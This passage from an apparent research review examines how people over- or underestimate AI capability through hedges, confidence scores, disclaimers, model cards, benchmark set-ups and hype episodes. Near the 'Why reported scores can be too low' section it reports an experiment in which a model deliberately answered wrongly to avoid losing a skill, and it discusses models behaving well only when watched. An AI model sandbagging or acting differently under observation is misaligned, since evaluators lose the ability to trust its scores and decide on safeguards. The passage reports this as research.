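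The 122 participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants were more confident in the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time.

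The choice of questions may account for some of the overestimation. Steyvers and colleagues included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Readers who were used to seeing models do better had reason to expect more. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The other 179 participants saw explanations in three lengths, which opened with words such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones 34. Participants were much less confident when the wording was less certain. They were also more confident in longer explanations, although the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

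Steyvers and colleagues simulated the effect of matching an explanation's wording to the model's internal confidence by analysing only the judgements where the two happened to match. When internal confidence was low, for example, they kept judgements of explanations containing "I am not sure" and dropped those containing "I am sure". In the remaining judgements, readers were substantially better calibrated than with ordinary explanations and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their calibration was still generally worse than the models' own. No group used a system whose wording always matched.

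More accurate beliefs about the model did not lead participants to more accurate answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to improve on a doubtful answer, though outside the experiment they could have looked it up.

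Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound more certain than they should. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones. Also, once a model has produced an answer, the text most likely to follow may be text that supports it.

### Hedging words

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedges on 404 US adults, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw AI answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. In two groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but…"). Kim and colleagues chose which answers to hedge at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

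| Group | Participants correct when the AI was right | Participants correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% |

First-person hedges raised overall accuracy from 64% to 73%. Impersonal ones raised it to 68%, an increase that could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people in both groups still did worse than people who had no AI.

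Hedges also led people to reject correct answers. In the impersonal group, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI's answer was right, and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when the answer was wrong. First-person hedges had smaller effects, lowering accuracy by about 4 points on right answers and raising it by about 8 on wrong ones. These comparisons were exploratory, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

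Whether such hedges help depends on how often the AI is right. The AI in this experiment was right 50% of the time, and at that rate impersonal hedges placed at random raise people's accuracy slightly. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, random hedges would lower their accuracy by about 9 percentage points on the hedged answers. To avoid lowering accuracy overall, that AI would have to hedge its wrong answers at about seven times the rate of its right ones.

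First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges). Microsoft cites this experiment and includes first-person hedges in its design guidance, but it warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with real users.

People may also interpret similar phrases very differently. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on trivia answers that opened with various phrases. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so chance may explain part of the gap between the last two. Still, a developer who chooses a phrase by intuition could easily lead people to rely on an answer much more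 or less than intended.

### Numbers attached to answers

Confidence statements are less ambiguous in numbers than in words. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) had 72 people predict whether individuals in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar individuals.

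The confidence scores improved trust calibration. People who saw them followed the AI more often than people who did not, but only when its confidence was above 80%. People without scores followed it about equally often at every confidence level. However, the scores did not make final decisions significantly more accurate.

This is less surprising given that participants were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence, even the lowest. With only two possible answers, their best policy was to follow the AI whenever they disagreed with it, so knowing when to doubt it could not help them. When the AI was confident, they rarely disagreed with it anyway.

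Zhang and colleagues expect confidence scores to be more useful when people know things that the AI doesn't. They tried to create this situation by giving some participants an extra fact about each individual, but the extra fact made no significant difference. The experiment had only nine people in each of eight groups, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which confidence scores did improve people's performance.

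More detailed confidence scores aren't necessarily better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 US graduates medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no confidence information, a second saw one score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw the answer with uncertain words highlighted.

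In every group, between 62% and 66% of final answers were correct, with no significant differences between groups. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often, by about 6 points whether the AI was right or wrong. Scores for each step made people check less. They clicked a source link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores.

Highlighting may mislead people because it marks words that were hard to predict, which are not always the false ones. A model might split its probability between "large" and "big" when either word would be correct, or give a very high probability to each word of a false sentence.

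The experiment can't show whether the detail or the quality of the scores mattered more, because Villavicencio and colleagues used a different method to produce the scores at each level of detail. They also didn't select answers by the quality of their scores, because they wanted to show people what current methods produce. If the scores were often too confident, people had little chance of improving their accuracy by following them.

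### When the stated confidence is wrong

Even a moderate error in an AI's stated confidence can be harmful. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the participant's group.

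| Average stated confidence | How often people took the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An error of ten points in either direction therefore reduced the AI's benefit by roughly 40%. The underconfident AI led people to reject good advice, and the overconfident one led them to accept bad advice. Fewer than three in ten people with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem.

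In a second experiment, also with 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was over- or underconfident and gave them feedback on each practice answer. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI then recognised the problem, but they also trusted its predictions less, even though these were as accurate as before. People with the overconfident AI accepted less bad advice but rejected more good advice, and the extra information did not significantly improve their results. They would have done best to subtract ten points from the stated confidence and keep using the predictions, but they seem to have stopped trusting both.

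Developers often get a confidence figure by asking the model for one, which Steyvers and colleagues describe as less accurate than reading the probabilities. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested this method on 11 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

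The models were most overconfident on difficult questions. In one test, they guessed the age at which someone would die, given only the person's sex and an age they had reached. They also estimated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculated the real chance from official US life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average estimate was 34%, but the real chance was under 10%. On easier tests, such as science questions and reading comprehension, nearly all the models were underconfident.

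A user can't correct this by subtracting nine points from every figure, because that would make the underconfidence on easy questions worse. The pattern may arise simply because stated confidence responds only partly to difficulty, which would make it too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The nine-point average also depends on the mix of questions, which included a set where about half the answers were deliberately false.

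On the lifespan test, average confidence was much closer to average score for models trained to reason before answering (53.5% and 54.2%) than for the other models (66.5% and 52.8%). If later models have continued to improve, advice to ignore a model's stated confidence will become outdated. Tests by Rabanser and colleagues suggest that calibration, at least, has improved.

People who use agents often need to estimate the chance of success before the work starts. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at each of 1,140 programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could do. Newer and larger models generally did not predict more accurately, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

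Barkan and colleagues also offered models nine tasks in a row, with a $1 reward for each success and a $1 penalty for each failure. They chose tasks so that each model could do about half. Some models, including Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, became more selective after failures and earned more, but every model kept overestimating its chances of success. The models' choices were roughly consistent with their own estimates, so their poor decisions came mainly from those estimates.

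In longer software tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new estimate of their chance of success after each step. Only four got significantly better at predicting whether they would succeed, and Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as the work went on. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the result is still a good reason to test an agent's progress reports against finished work before relying on them.

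### Standing notices

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* reports the largest experiment on notices. Participants discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that researchers had instructed to take their side. Warnings about sycophancy barely changed the chatbot's influence. A plainer banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured, from trust in the chatbot to willingness to make amends.

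The experiment had about 650 people in each of four groups, enough to detect fairly small effects. However, none of the banners warned that the chatbot might get facts wrong, and the researchers ask whether such warnings are equally weak. A warning about factual errors might have more effect, because people can look up a fact more easily than they can find out who was to blame for a quarrel.

Other evidence is mixed. Villavicencio and colleagues cite work by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a model's limits reduced excessive trust. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) describes studies in which disclaimers made people more cautious, but adds that they often make no difference to experienced users.

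A general notice probably does little, partly because most people already know the information it contains, as Eom and colleagues' survey found. Many of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants checked answers even when they saw no confidence information, because they knew that AI makes mistakes. A notice might still remind people to check, but they can't learn from it how often the system is wrong.

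Todkar (2026) argues in *The Transparency Trap* that AI disclaimers create overconfidence, but the data don't support this. Fifty-two people rated short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI that had either no disclaimer or a disclaimer in one of three positions. On average, they rated the disclaimer's influence on them between 3.12 and 3.40 out of 5, with no significant difference between positions. Paragraphs without a disclaimer had the lowest average, but people still reported moderate influence from a disclaimer they hadn't seen, which casts doubt on the measure.

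Todkar's argument about overconfidence relies on written comments. One participant, for example, had more confidence in the information because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. That reaction is believable and may resemble the higher trust that Ventura and colleagues found after showing people an AI's weaknesses. But Todkar did not compare people's trust with the accuracy of the paragraphs, so the study can't show whether anyone was overconfident.

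Todkar also suggests that people stop paying attention to notices they see often (habituation). The evidence is that a banner above the AI paragraphs scored 3.11 for influence, compared with 3.12 for no disclaimer, but this difference is far too small to mean anything. Habituation is still plausible. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested a disclaimer against other ways of reducing overreliance, acknowledges that the disclaimer's effect may not last in long-term use.

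Neither Todkar's study nor the experiment on sycophancy could measure habituation, because people saw the notices only briefly. A proper test would show a notice to some users for several weeks, leave it out for others, and record how often each group checked the answers. It could also test whether a notice that appears only beside doubtful answers keeps people's attention longer.

### Labels on work made with AI

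Developers and publishers can also disclose that AI produced a work. If readers rate the work lower because of the label, regardless of its quality, the label could make them underestimate AI. *Warning labels* cites a 2024 paper by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, which reports in its title that AI can help people feel heard, but "an AI label diminishes this impact". Those readers may not have misjudged the writing, because part of feeling heard is believing that a person listened. The same label on a tax calculation would be less likely to change the work's value.

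Evidence from other kinds of work is mixed. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* reports that explicit AI labels can make people sceptical, or harder to persuade, if they feel misled. But labelling text as AI-generated doesn't consistently change how toxic it seems to people.

People don't always prefer human advice. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. A good record also increased trust in the AI advisers more than in the human ones. But the AI and human advisers wrote different arguments, and the AI may have argued better, so the experiment didn't test the effect of labels. To do that, researchers would have to show people the same work with and without a label, using both high- and low-quality work.

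If labels do lower ratings regardless of quality, they could also distort beliefs about AI indirectly. People who expect lower ratings for disclosing AI use have a reason to hide it. Readers would then recognise AI's contribution mostly when the work was bad enough to reveal it, and so would underestimate what AI can do.

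## Audits of model cards and evaluation reports

Companies that buy AI systems and officials who write rules about them have usually seen little of the systems' work, so they depend on model cards, system cards and evaluation reports. Auditors have checked large numbers of these documents and found a good deal missing. Even an accurate document can give readers the wrong idea of what a system can do.

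### From model cards to evaluation cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a short document with each trained model. The card would explain what the model is for and how the developers tested it, with separate scores for different conditions and groups of people. Their two examples were a model that detects smiling faces and one that detects toxic comments.

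Separate scores for each group show errors that an average hides. A smile detector that is right 90% of the time overall might be right only 70% of the time for older people, so a care home that saw only the overall score would overestimate how well the detector works for its residents.

A short model card can cover a smile detector, which does one job. Developers of chatbots began to publish longer documents, called system cards, because a chatbot does thousands of jobs and the product built around the model also affects how it behaves. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic now uses the same name for its documents about Claude. These cards usually cover safety tests and safeguards as well as capability scores, and some are more than a hundred pages long.

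*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) organises the information around test results instead. Its website collects scores from developers, leaderboards and outside testers. For each score, it shows which benchmark, and which part of it, produced the score, how the testers marked the answers, who reported the result and which details are missing. For example, a reported GPT-5 score of 99.4% on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, refers to the advanced questions in one shortened version of it. The site has a detailed view for researchers and a plain-language view for officials and other non-specialists.

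"Capability card" has no settled meaning. It could refer to the performance section of a model card, the capability chapters of a system card, or an evaluation card. The evaluation card is the closest match because it is designed to record both the task and the conditions of a test.

### What developers leave out

The best-known early audit is *What's documented in AI?* (2024), which covers 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. According to the summary in *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026), the sections that developers most often left empty included evaluation and limitations, which readers most need to judge capability. The study is now mainly of historical interest. It also provides little evidence about products such as ChatGPT, whose developers don't share the underlying models on Hugging Face.

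*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what each disclosed for its main model. Twelve of the 13 published capability test results, but only two, AI21 Labs and IBM, published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat those tests. None reported how far the test questions overlapped with the model's training data, so readers could not tell how much of a score might come from memorization.

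Developers disclosed less about risk than about capability. Four of the 13 developers tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out, and three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability scores help developers sell a model, while disclosing risks could expose them to lawsuits.

The average score on the Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Wan and colleagues describe this as a deterioration, but they had also changed the questions. Of the 100 questions in 2025, nine were unchanged, 36 were adapted and 55 were new. Some also became stricter. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A company that disclosed the same information in both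 years could therefore have lost points.

Some of the decline is real. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The number of companies willing to fill in a report for the Index also fell from 14 to seven. But the 18-point fall does not measure how much less companies now disclose.

Auditors can also miss information that a company has published. For six companies that did not submit a report, Wan and colleagues searched public documents themselves and had an AI agent do the same. On average per company, the agent found relevant information the researchers had missed on 13 questions, and the researchers found information the agent had missed on eight. When companies saw their draft scores and replied, the average score rose by nearly ten points.

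Xu and colleagues found the same problem when they audited 26 models that write code for information about ethical sourcing, such as the use of copyrighted code and the pay of data workers. The models averaged 1.77 out of 5 when the researchers read only the model cards, and 2.82 when they also read the documents the cards referred to. Using the cards alone, they counted 14 large declines in disclosure between one release and the next, and seven large improvements. When they included those documents, they counted seven large declines and 16 large improvements.

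An audit limited to model cards can make developers look more secretive than they are, and can even get the trend in disclosure wrong. But a busy buyer is unlikely to find information elsewhere that a team of researchers missed.

### A hundred thousand test results

By June 2026, Reuel and colleagues had collected 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Their main findings sound alarming without explanation.

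| Finding | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Entries lacking a setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Documentation fields filled in for the median benchmark | 10.7% | 635 benchmarks |
| Model and benchmark pairs that only one party had reported | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs |
| Groups of scores that differed by more than the 5% threshold | 51.9% | 181 groups with several reporters |

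For most tests, Reuel and colleagues looked for just two settings: temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of agents, they also looked for the test plan and its limits, but no entry had either. On 180 pairs that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders' entries contained an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' entries contained none.

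A rate of exactly zero may reflect how the researchers collected the data. They took results from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers, so the database might omit a temperature that a developer had stated in a long PDF. The 96.5% figure is good evidence that people who look up a score seldom find the settings beside it, but weaker evidence that the settings were never published.

The 10.7% median requires even more caution. It equals three of 28 fields, and most of the other fields come from descriptions that a separate program writes for each benchmark. That program had covered only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a description were 93% complete and the rest were 11% complete. The median is therefore low mostly because two thirds of the benchmarks did not yet have a description, and their creators may have documented them well elsewhere.

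The 98.2% figure shows that readers can rarely compare two independent measurements of the same thing. Outsiders, not developers, reported most of the results. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general ones and 0.8% on safety ones. The lack of a second measurement matters most for agents, because the details of a test can greatly affect the score and developers are most often the only source.

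The 51.9% is the easiest figure to misuse, because it represents 94 of only 181 groups. Reuel and colleagues also counted by pairs of model and benchmark, and found a difference above the threshold in 7.2% of the pairs with several reporters. A journalist could accurately write that testers disagree half the time or one time in 14. The figures probably differ because most of these pairs, which number about 900, had no score on the same metric from two organisations, so no disagreement could show up. If so, the 51.9% better indicates how often comparable scores disagree, but it comes from a small and unrepresentative sample. The threshold also doesn't account for chance, and two runs of the same short benchmark can easily differ by five points.

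Some of the differences are too large to be due to chance. Three organisations reported GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a 500-question mathematics test, with figures ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. Someone who saw the lowest score would expect about 14 times as many errors as someone who saw the highest. On another test, one organisation gave Llama 3.2 a score of 20.9% and another gave it 61.8%, but Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so they may have tested different models.

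### One model, two scores

A developer can report a score correctly and still mislead readers about what it means. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. Solving a game in fewer moves earns a higher score. People can solve all the games. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI models scored under 1%.

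ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September tests of the model in two set-ups. In the standard set-up, which is the same for every developer's models, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted set-up, it keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and OpenAI's software condenses the record when it gets too long. The testers also varied how much reasoning the model did.

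| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

All twelve scores are accurate. ARC Prize uses the standard set-up to compare models under equal conditions, and the adapted one to find out what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A company that runs Astra with OpenAI's own tools would probably get results closer to the adapted scores, but a buyer who plans to run the model in other software could get much worse results.

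OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without naming the set-up in that sentence. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including its own, then compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored in the standard set-up. Astra's best score in the standard set-up was 62.7%. That was still eight times Sol's score, so the reports were right that progress had been fast, but they credited the model with gains that came from the software around it.

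The gap had not closed by November, when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted set-up and 70.3% with the standard one. Faisal (2026) mentioned the adapted set-up when reporting the perfect score in *ARC Prize 2026*, but the table on ARC Prize's *Results* page shows a single ARC-AGI-3 score for each model, which for GPT-6.2 is 100%. Someone who copies that figure into a presentation will probably not mention the set-up.

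Even with the set-up attached, a perfect score covers only the games in the test. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize warns that they do not represent the complexity of the real world. A manager who concludes from the 100% that Astra can handle any unfamiliar situation at work is overestimating it, or at least has no evidence for the belief.

### When the test is faulty

Audits sometimes show that the benchmark itself is flawed. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software faults, using 500 problems that human programmers checked in a 2024 review organised by OpenAI. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring the best models. Its audit had found that some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and that many of the automatic tests it examined rejected correct solutions.

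These two faults bias scores in opposite directions. Suppose 50 of the 500 problems reject every correct solution, and models have memorised the solutions to another 50. A model that can really solve 70% of such problems would score 66%, which is too low. One that can solve only 40% would score 42%, which is too high. The measured gap between the two models would be 24 percentage points instead of 30.

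The faults are even more misleading near the top of the scale. In this example, a model that solved everything by skill could not score above 90%, so a score of 93% would be a sign of memorising, though most readers would take it as a sign of skill. Developers could help by reporting how much the test overlaps with their training data, but Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies did so.

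### Half the time

METR's time horizon is one of the most quoted measures of AI progress, and people often misread it. A model with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, however long the model takes.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and the tasks it can do reliably are much shorter. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. In a simple version, the odds equal the time horizon divided by the task's length. A model with a 12-hour horizon then has odds of 12 ÷ 3 on a three-hour task, or four successes for every failure, which is an 80% success rate.

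| Success rate required | Longest task for a model with a 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 95% | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes |

The real curve is steeper for some models and flatter for others, so these figures are only illustrative. Even so, a manager who needs 99% reliability and hears "12 hours" could be wrong by a factor of 100.

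Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, at about 12 hours. The report labels the figure correctly, but its headline, "Closed handles 8-to-12-hour tasks", omits the 50% success rate. ("Closed" models are those that nobody outside the company can download.) The report also says that either a closed or an open model "does the job" for tasks under eight hours. But by Mozilla's own estimate of the gap between them, the open model's horizon would be about seven hours, so it should fail roughly half of the tasks of that length.

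Readers can also underestimate a model by dismissing it because it fails half the time. Suppose a 12-hour task costs £600 to do by hand, an attempt by AI costs £20, and checking the result costs £50. Trying the AI first, and doing the task by hand if it fails, costs an average of £370. A 50% success rate is therefore valuable if someone can spot failures cheaply, but dangerous if they can't. The time horizon alone doesn't show which of these situations a company is in.

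### Why reported scores can be too low

Poor elicitation is probably the most common reason a score understates a model's best performance. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, Astra scored 17.5% with low reasoning effort, half of what it scored with none. A tester who had tried only that setting would have reported 17.5% for a model that can score 99.9% in an adapted set-up. The adapted set-up also cost less, at about $19,000 for the best run compared with $26,000 in the standard one.

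Before Astra came out, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argued that the standard set-up understated GPT-5.6 Sol's capability. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official test threw away the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's two changes were to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out such features to compare different companies' models fairly.

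A developer that can choose the test set-up will choose one that makes its model look good, and if every developer does this, nobody can compare the scores. But people use models through products whose developers have already chosen a set-up, so a score from a standard set-up may underestimate what the model can do for them. Publishing both scores, as ARC Prize now does, lets readers choose the one that matches their situation.

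Scores also understate capability when they describe an old version. Wan and colleagues audited the models that companies considered their main ones in May 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them. All 13 companies published a log of changes to their models, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, published no system for naming and retiring versions. Without one, a deployer may be unable to tell whether a report describes the model it is using. Xu and colleagues found documents attached to the wrong model or release, which could lead readers to overestimate or underestimate a model's capability.

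A model may also deliberately do badly because it infers that it is being tested. In a 2024 experiment by the safety organisation Apollo Research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately got arithmetic questions wrong after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove the skill. The researchers had planted that information, so the experiment shows that a model can hide an ability, but not how often this happens in ordinary tests. Hidden abilities matter most in tests for dangerous skills, such as helping to make a weapon, where a falsely low score could lead a developer to release a model without enough safeguards.

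Test awareness can also make a model look better than it is. If a model behaves well only when there are signs that it is being watched, a report on its honesty or obedience will overstate how well it behaves in normal use. Reuel and colleagues list test awareness among the issues evaluators should address before they start, but an evaluator who finds signs of it still can't easily tell how much it changed the score.

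### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give businesses that build products on them enough documentation to understand what the models can and can't do. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duty began.

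The Act's minimum requirements for model documentation are less demanding than its aim. The documentation must include the tasks a model is meant for, its licence, the kinds of input it accepts and some information about its training data, but it doesn't have to include test scores. Developers also don't have to make it public.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants, are closer to what a deployer needs. Providers must state how accurate these systems are and describe known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them until December 2027 at the latest.

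California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of the largest models. When they release a new model, they must publish its intended uses, any restrictions on its use, and the languages and types of output it supports. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

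An accountancy firm could read every disclosure that SB 53 and the general-purpose rules require and still not know how often a model gets a tax calculation wrong. The laws may make companies more open in other ways. Wan and colleagues found that signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher than other companies. But most of the difference came from topics such as usage policies, and the signatories may have been more open to begin with.

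### Do the documents improve readers' judgement?

Auditors check whether information is present, which is much easier than finding out whether it helps anyone. One expert interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) thought that standard cards looked more like summaries of academic papers than general introductions to a model. Another said that people without machine learning training don't necessarily know what to look for, and wondered how many would read all the documentation before starting work.

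*What's documented in AI?* reports an experiment in which a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had almost no documentation. The researchers then compared the models' weekly downloads with those of similar models. The two batches of the experiment gave different results, and the researchers note that the sample was small. Even a clear rise in downloads would not have shown that the cards improved anyone's judgement. People might download a model more often because they had underestimated it and the card corrected them, or because the card led them to overestimate it.

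In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public used either a short card or a long report on the risks and benefits of an AI system. Developers rated the card 67 out of 100 for ease of use and the report 59. Many participants liked how quickly they could understand the card, but some found it too simple for complex decisions. The researchers also assessed how well people did a task with each document, but did not compare participants' beliefs about the system's capability with its real performance.

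The evidence on evaluation cards is more limited. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who run tests or use the results, whom they recruited through their own contacts. Most of the feedback was positive, and one policy specialist said the site saved a huge amount of time. The researchers plan more user studies. They acknowledge that developers might present a high completeness score as proof of a good test, when it measures only whether the fields are filled in.

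None of these studies tested whether reading a model card helps people judge an AI's capability more accurately. Experiments with simpler information suggest it might. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), for example, people did a task better with an AI's help when they had any information about its performance than when they had none. But the paper also warns that impressive performance figures, presented uncritically, can sometimes lead people to rely on an AI too much.

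Researchers could use the two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra to test which disclosure best helps buyers predict the model's performance. They could tell one group of buyers only that it scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, tell a second only that it scored 70.3%, give a third both scores with an explanation of the set-ups, and give a fourth no score. Each buyer would predict how often the model would succeed at a list of tasks from their own work, using software they already have. The researchers would then run the tasks to see which group's predictions were closest, and whether any of the three descriptions led to better predictions than no score.

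## Case histories of claims that fed hype or dismissal

Few people read system cards. Most learn what AI can do from social media posts, advertisements, product names or headlines about studies. Tracing one claim from its source to its audience can show where an accurate result became an inaccurate belief, who noticed, and whether the correction went too far. Case histories can't show how often this happens, because they tend to cover claims that started an argument and leave out accurate claims that everyone accepted and false ones that no one checked.

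### Two announcements about Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems before he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website that marks each one open or solved. "Open" means only that Bloom does not know of a solution. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that 111 problems went from open to solved on the site between the start of 2024 and August 2025, in some cases because someone had found or checked a years-old proof.

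eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that in October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, accurately described ten problems as "listed as open" on Thomas Bloom's Erdős Problems website. Kevin Weil, the company's vice-president for science, then falsely announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Weil deleted the post, and The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted their mistake.

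The search itself was useful. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that mathematicians usually look for an old result by following chains of references or guessing the phrase another author used. With GPT-5, they could enter the problem itself. One problem comes from a 100-page paper that lists many others and has about 700 citations, so a solution to it could easily go unnoticed.

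The correction led to another error. In a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (2025), Olson wrote that GPT-5 had "regurgitated" answers from the internet "as its own", and that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines looked "ever fuzzier". But GPT-5 had supplied references to other people's work, and it was Weil's post that had presented the solutions as new. The episode was good evidence that OpenAI's staff had not checked a claim before posting it, but very weak evidence about what the company's models would be able to do.

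Seven months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. The conjecture is about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. A line of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. By rescaling the grid, Erdős got slightly more, n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the model proved that for infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

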